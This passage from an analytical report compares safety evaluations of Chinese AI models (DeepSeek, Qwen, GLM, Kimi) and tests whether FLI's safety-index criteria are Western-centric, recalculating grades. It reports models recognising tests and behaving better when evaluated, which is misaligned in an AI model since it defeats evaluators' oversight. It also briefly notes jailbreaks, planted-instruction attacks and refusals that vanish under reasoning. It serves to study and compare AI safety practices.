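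The first score could have wrongly reassured readers if the team had published it without checking. CAISI tries to catch such errors by reproducing some of the developer's own scores, but for GLM-5.2 it used science and mathematics questions, which might not reveal a problem with tools. Scores also vary without any error. GLM-5.2 got 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in its joint report with UK AISI, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

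The Japanese results also provide a rare check on whether a Chinese company reported its own score honestly. Z.ai had reported about 8.70 points for GLM-5.3. CAISI got about 9.8, taking the best of three attempts at each task, and the Japanese institute got 8.34 from one attempt. Z.ai's figure lies between the two, so the company neither hid nor exaggerated the danger, at least on this test.

**Language.** CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. Stanford's suites use English prompts, so their scores don't show how a model responds to harmful requests in Chinese, the language most of these companies' domestic users would write in.

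The evaluations tested different versions of the developers' models. FLI's evidence on Z.ai combines two models, GLM-5 for risk assessment and GLM-5.1 for the benchmarks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 followed two months later. The mismatch is worse for Alibaba. The model that did so well on HELM Safety is a closed "Max" model, while Shanghai AI Lab tested older and often much smaller models that anyone can download, so the two results could both be right.

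A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models showed almost no awareness of being tested until early 2026, but had nearly caught up with American models within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Good results for recent models from either country therefore deserve more suspicion than good results from 2025.

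The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further and warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That is possible, but it's an argument for better tests, not a finding against any particular model. The committee also has an interest in whether Chinese models are judged safe, because its report's first set of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

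### The results by model family

| Family | Tests from outside China | Chinese-run tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 easy to jailbreak and hijack; V4 apparently less cautious than GLM-5.2 | R1 and V3 on the wrong side of the warning lines for biology and chemistry; misuse risk falling by late 2025 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Very good scores on the benchmark suites | All six models on the wrong side of those lines; misuse risk falling by late 2025 |
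| Z.ai's GLM | Very good benchmark scores; GLM-5.2 better protected than other Chinese models but weaker than American ones | A hacking score for GLM-4.7; CAICT's four safety ratings don't name the models |
| Moonshot's Kimi | K3's safeguards did not stop hacking tasks | A hacking score for Kimi K2 |

The most direct comparison is of DeepSeek's R1, because CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab both tested the May 2025 version. CAISI attacked the model with jailbreaks and planted instructions, while Shanghai AI Lab combined tests of its knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry with tests of whether it refused direct requests. Both found its safeguards weaker than those of the leading American models. DeepSeek's own paper on R1 had conceded that a jailbroken model could produce dangerous plans.

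Shanghai AI Lab found that R1 solved 25% of the CyBench hacking challenges, while CAISI found that it solved 35.5%. CAISI also measured 40% for DeepSeek's V3.1, which is exactly Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line. CAISI's higher figures are probably closer to the truth, because Shanghai AI Lab made only limited efforts to elicit the models' capabilities. If so, DeepSeek reached the yellow line within weeks of Shanghai AI Lab's report.

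The harsh evidence about Alibaba's models comes from Chinese evaluators. CAISI's published evaluations cover Qwen mainly in a comparison of censorship, and Qwen gets flattering results on Western benchmarks. Shanghai AI Lab, however, found that many of Qwen's refusals disappeared when the model was allowed to reason, so Americans are not the only ones who find fault with Chinese safeguards. The models the lab tested are now old, and Concordia AI's monitoring found some improvement afterwards. It remains unclear how safe the current Max models are against a determined attacker.

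No Chinese assessor has published a named result on how well the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM models work, so Chinese and Western tests of these models can only be compared on hacking ability. GLM-4.7 scored about half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests in Shanghai, and GLM-5.2 scored a little over half as much as Opus 4.8 in CAISI's tests. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, and weak safeguards matter more as that gap narrows.

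On political content, the testers disagree about what counts as a fault. CAISI thought R1-0528 censored too much, calling it the most censored Chinese model it had tested, while CAICT and Ant Group worried that R1 censored too little, leaving sensitive content in its reasoning. Better testing would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about norms, and the FLI grades do not count it.

### Weak safeguards and the disclosure explanation

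For DeepSeek's 2025 models, poor disclosure alone doesn't explain the low grades. If DeepSeek tested R1 thoroughly before release but never said so, it would have known that a common jailbreak defeated the model's refusals, and it released the weights anyway. If it didn't run such tests, it tested too little. Publishing more would have helped outsiders tell which happened, but neither is good practice. The Chinese results make it hard to argue that disclosure alone explains the low grades for Alibaba's open models of the same period.

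A defender of the companies could reply that refusals are a poor measure of an open-weight developer's effort on safety, because users can remove them and a sensible developer might therefore put little work into them. Strict refusals can also block legitimate work. According to Axios, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Some of the answers that make a model look lax in a test of hacking requests are useful to people defending computers.

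This reply is somewhat convincing for hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, but much less so for dangerous biology. A developer who thinks refusals are futile still has other options, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or holding back the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. DeepSeek had announced nothing comparable before its December 2026 policy.

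Z.ai is the one developer for which the disclosure explanation largely holds. Outside evaluators found GLM-5.2 better protected than its Chinese competitors, and the hacking score the company published for GLM-5.3 held up in two independent checks. Z.ai's F in Risk Assessment probably understates the work behind its more recent models. But GLM-5.2 readily answered sensitive biological questions, a weakness that fuller disclosure would not have fixed.

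The pattern isn't specific to Chinese models either, since Mistral's and xAI's models also did badly in some of the Chinese-run tests. FLI grades some things that model tests can't measure, such as whether an engineer at Alibaba could safely report a concern, so the low governance grades have to be judged on other evidence.

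## Testing the charge that the criteria are Western-centric

Model tests can't show whether a company deserves a low grade for governance or disclosure. Those grades depend on what the assessor chose to look for, and a Western assessor may have chosen practices that Western companies happen to follow.

### The charge and who makes it

The strongest version of the charge is that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) took the practices of a few American companies, such as publishing policies and signing voluntary codes, and treated them as a universal standard of safety. Chinese companies have had less reason to adopt these practices because the state sets the rules. If the charge is right, Z.ai's D- partly measures how closely the company resembles Anthropic, and readers mistake it for a measure of how careful the company is.

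The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has itself come closest to saying that the criteria are Western-centric. In July 2025, when Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek both failed, FLI noted that it was scoring companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which it called "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI, while the United States and Britain had passed no such law. That contrast is weaker now that three American states have legislated on frontier AI, but the concession about norms still stands. In June 2026, FLI told its reviewers that a fair comparison between Chinese and American companies was "challenging". It had included its briefing on Chinese law partly to "reduce systematic bias in grading".

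No named critic seems to have argued in detail, in English or Chinese, that the FLI Index's criteria are Western-centric. Mistral has complained publicly about the index, but its complaint was about open-source models. Concordia AI lists a November 2025 article in which, according to the headline, DeepSeek and Alibaba researchers endorse China's "misunderstood" regulatory framework, which suggests a related grievance.

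Xuechen Chen, a political scientist at Northeastern University in London, makes a related argument about the control of AI content rather than safety indices. She says that people who attribute China's AI controls to authoritarian government are repeating a "stereotypical narrative" (Northeastern University, 2026). In a paper she co-wrote, she argues that traditional values and commercial interests have also led to self-regulation. Her argument partly undercuts the charge against FLI, because if Chinese companies already regulate themselves to keep their customers, self-governance is less foreign to them than FLI supposed.

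### Sorting the 37 indicators

One way to test the charge is to ask, for each indicator, whether a company in Beijing or Hangzhou could meet it without joining a Western scheme or adopting a Western legal form. The answer is fairly clearly yes for 23 of the 37 indicators. Three are built around Western institutions, and the other 11 are open to dispute.

| Domain | Any company could meet | Built around Western institutions | Disputed |
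|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | All 6 | None | None |
| Current Harms | 6: four benchmark suites, watermarking, privacy | None | 3: protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, safety incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | All 4 | None | None |
| Existential Safety | 2: internal monitoring, technical research | None | 2: existential safety strategy, support for outside researchers |
| Governance & Accountability | 1: publishing a whistleblowing policy | 1: company structure | 2: quality of that policy, reporting culture |
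| Information Sharing | 4: system prompts, behaviour specifications, FLI's survey, leaders' statements on extreme risk | 2: G7 reporting, EU code | 4: Seoul commitments, superintelligence statement, incident reporting, policy engagement |

The four Safety Frameworks indicators belong in the first group, because the risk policy that DeepSeek published after FLI's July edition shows that a company can write a safety framework under Chinese law. Others might count these indicators as disputed, because Western companies started the custom of publishing such documents. FLI's layout may also matter, because it sets the EU code and American state laws beside individual items in companies' frameworks but summarizes Chinese rules separately. FLI says the European and American material is only context, but a reviewer could easily treat it as the standard.

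Some of the disputes have little to do with nationality. A company that releases its weights will do badly on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training that can remove refusals), wherever it is based. The worry also exists in China. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that using fine-tuning to remove models' safety measures could make bioterrorism easier.

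Other disputed indicators may favour the Chinese companies. FLI's record of incidents depends heavily on lawsuits and investigative journalism, which have produced more evidence against American companies. To assess support for outside researchers, FLI looks for grants and for mentors in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and found neither at the three Chinese companies. But it credits all three with giving researchers "de facto" deep access by releasing model weights, and notes that DeepSeek also publishes versions of its models saved partway through training.

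Z.ai's Peng Zhang is the only chief executive among the nine companies to have signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, even though this criterion looks like a test of support for FLI's own cause. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of their leaders did.

The evidence on incident reporting is also mixed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives the American and British government testing centres as examples of bodies a company might inform, and it credits four American companies for an information-sharing agreement within their own industry group. For the three Chinese companies, it repeats one summary of their legal duties and says nothing about what each has reported. However, FLI also says that OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body. In December 2025, it said that Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting gave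 companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators than Western companies had.

### The indicators that look most Western

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process asks developers to complete a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. FLI records no submission from the three Chinese companies and adds that they are "not based in G7 nation". Reviewers could have excused the companies for that reason, but nobody outside the panel knows whether they did. Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries and didn't submit answers either.

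The EU's code of practice is open to foreign companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it, xAI has signed one chapter, and Meta has declined. FLI found no public stance on it from the Chinese companies. The code is foreign to them but still relevant, because the EU's AI Act also covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe.

For company structure, FLI looks for legally binding commitments that put safety ahead of profit. One of its main examples is the public benefit corporation, an American legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI use. FLI lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud only as "For-profit company", but it does the same for Meta and Mistral, and for Google DeepMind it adds only that the company is part of Google. This indicator therefore separates two American companies from nearly all the others.

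The same thing happens elsewhere in the index. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy or a detailed specification of how their models should behave. Only Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. FLI chose indicators for the July 2025 edition partly with the stated aim of "rewarding exceptional practices", which will tend to favour what the leading companies already do. The criteria fit the practices of a few leading companies better than those of Western companies in general.

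Whistleblowing accounts for three of the four governance indicators. FLI scores each whistleblowing policy on 29 points drawn from an ISO standard, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some additions for AI. A few of these points depend on outside institutions. For example, a company gets marks for protecting employees who go to the press when other routes have failed. FLI says that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so a Chinese company would find that promise hard to make. But most of the 29 points cover measures that a company can arrange itself in any country, such as an anonymous channel, a reply within seven days or training for managers.

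DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero on all 29. Z.ai skipped this part of FLI's survey, so its zero may partly reflect missing evidence. Alibaba averaged 0.5 out of 10 because of a code of ethics that FLI found in an American securities filing. Mistral also averaged 0.5, although it is based in the EU, whose directive supplied some of the criteria. Anthropic came first with only 5.7.

The most obvious omission is the December 2024 commitments. All three Chinese companies signed them, but FLI has no indicator for them, though it has one for the Seoul commitments. FLI's Safety Frameworks sheet does quote the expanded July 2025 version in the column for the three companies, marked "just for reference". Reviewers gave a little credit for signing, although one dismissed the commitments as generic. Z.ai may even have benefited, because FLI set it beside the Chinese text although it had also signed the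 stricter Seoul text, which FLI used for Mistral.

### Recalculating the grades

FLI publishes a letter for each domain but a number only for the overall score, so any recalculation has to use ranges. If each letter's numerical value is the bottom of its band, a D means at least 1.0 and less than 1.3, and an F means below 0.7. Multiplying the overall score by six gives a company's total across the six domains, which is about 5.28 for Z.ai, 5.22 for Alibaba Cloud and 2.82 for DeepSeek.

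A small correction would remove the G7 and EU indicators from Information Sharing and add one for the December 2024 commitments. Suppose that:

- reviewers give every indicator in the domain equal weight, which FLI doesn't require;
- the Chinese companies got nothing for the two indicators that go;
- they would get an A+ for the new one.

Z.ai's score in the domain would rise by about 0.6, and its overall score would rise by a sixth of that, to 0.98. Alibaba Cloud's overall score would reach 0.97 and DeepSeek's about 0.57. All three would keep their current letter grades, even with these generous assumptions about the new indicator.

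A larger correction would drop the Governance and Information Sharing domains, since they contain nine of the 14 indicators that are Western or disputed. Z.ai's F and D in these domains are together worth between 1.00 and 1.98 points. Subtracting them from 5.28 leaves 3.30 to 4.28, an average of 0.83 to 1.07 over the other four domains. The table shows the same calculation for every company, next to its grade in Current Harms.

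| Company | Published score | Without Governance and Information Sharing | Current Harms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.25 to 2.42 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 to 2.25 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.77 to 1.92 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.14 to 1.33 | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.83 to 1.07 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.88 | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.73 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.53 | D- |
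| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.32 | F |

Without the two contested domains, Alibaba Cloud would still have a D- and DeepSeek an F, while Z.ai would keep its D- or just reach a D. Their scores would hardly move because they did about as badly, on average, in the other four domains. The leaders' scores would fall more, and the lead of Anthropic, the best American company, over Z.ai would shrink from 1.78 points to between 1.18 and 1.59. The contested domains therefore exaggerate the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai, but they don't cause Z.ai's low grade.

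Leaving out two domains can't rule out bias, because a reviewer who expects safety work to look American might mark a Chinese company down in every domain. The calculation also keeps Risk Assessment, which depends on what companies choose to publish.

Dropping a domain also gives no credit to a company that does the same job in another way. Suppose an assessor gave Chinese law and custom as much credit as Google DeepMind's practices, so that the three Chinese companies received Google DeepMind's grades of C- in Governance and B- in Information Sharing. With those grades counted as 1.7 and 2.7, Z.ai would score between 1.28 and 1.45, Alibaba Cloud between 1.22 and 1.32, and DeepSeek between 0.92 and 1.09. DeepSeek would no longer fail, and Z.ai would be roughly level with Meta, but the assessor would have to credit DeepSeek with a system of accountability that nobody outside the company has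 seen. Even then, all three would be more than half a point behind Google DeepMind.

Grading on Current Harms alone changes the order much more. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would come above Meta, xAI and Mistral, and one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight the assessor gives to documents compared with product behaviour. But this doesn't prove that the documents FLI asks for are peculiarly Western. Current Harms isn't a neutral measure either, because it gives credit for labelling and refusals, which Chinese rules already require. It also has the least to do with frontier risk.

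### A count that needs no Western institution

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, used a simpler measure. It looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 models (3.6%) had a result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

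Publishing a results table in Chinese on its own website should be enough for a company to score well on this measure. It doesn't need to sign a foreign code or adopt an American legal form. Most of these companies also promised in December 2024 to tell the public about risks, so the idea that developers should do this isn't foreign to them.

The percentage is probably too harsh a measure of how the companies treat their most important models. The nine developers averaged about 95 releases each, and many of these were presumably small models or minor variants that few companies anywhere would test separately. Many also came out before the 2024 pledge. China Economic Review gives no figure for Western developers, so the count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than others. The article also notes that the companies may have tested models privately. The count does show that disclosure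 is low even when FLI's criteria aren't used.

### Replies to the charge

FLI replies that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed. This shows that Western companies can fail, but not that the criteria are neutral. A biased test can still fail some of the companies it favours, and American-owned companies took all of the top four places.

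Comparing Mistral with DeepSeek is more informative, because they had similar disclosure habits but only Mistral had signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments. If reviewers gave much weight to Western codes, Mistral should have done clearly better in Information Sharing, but both companies got a D-. According to reviewers, Mistral's leaders have dismissed frontier risk more than any other company's, which may have offset some of the credit for signing. Even so, a European company gained little or nothing from joining the agreements that supposedly bias the index.

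xAI is weaker evidence. It failed partly because of its record of generating sexual images, which says little about how FLI would treat a Chinese company that lacks Western paperwork.

Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and FLI's first recommendation to the company in July 2025 was to publish it. Z.ai had publicly accepted that standard, so it can't call it an American imposition. This is a strong answer to the charge that the criteria are Western-centric, but it applies only to Z.ai, since Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign the Seoul commitments.

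Yi Zeng's place on the panel only partly answers the charge. He is one of seven reviewers, and the other six work in North America or Britain. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the Chinese companies' grades he influenced. His presence makes it less likely that the panel misunderstood Chinese practice. But he shares the other reviewers' concern about extreme risks, and a Chinese official who cared mainly about content and economic growth might have graded quite differently.

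### Different priorities

Chinese institutions may reasonably rank the dangers in a different order, and this part of the charge is the hardest to dismiss. In November 2025, CAICT set out a ranking based on how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that existing systems already cause come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over highly advanced AI gets medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely soon.

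FLI gives existential safety a sixth of the overall score and admits that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. An assessor who followed CAICT's ranking would give it much less weight. This disagreement is about how serious existential risk is, so better evidence about what each company does won't settle it.

Concordia AI reports that CAICT still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control as AI improves. A company that followed this advice would have something to report under FLI's indicators on internal monitoring and technical research.

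Other Chinese experts are closer to FLI's view:

- Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. It warned of risks to human survival and proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting the deployment of a model.
- Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have legal power to suspend the development of AI systems that could threaten humanity's existence.
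- Fudan University's *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), a governance index written from a "Global South" perspective, opens its introduction with the approach of artificial general intelligence and the urgency of governing it.

These views are not a national consensus. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. Concordia AI noticed that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety, and concluded that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion. Official guidance has changed since then, most clearly in the September 2026 framework, which warns about models that deceive evaluators. The range of Chinese opinion now overlaps a good deal with FLI's views, so concern about loss of control is not exclusively Western.

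The difference in priorities also explains little of the gap in grades. An assessor who agreed with CAICT could leave out Existential Safety. Z.ai would then score between 0.92 and 1.06, Alibaba Cloud between 0.91 and 1.04, and DeepSeek between 0.43 and 0.56. Existential Safety is also Anthropic's worst domain, so its score would rise to at least 2.85 and its lead over Z.ai would grow slightly.
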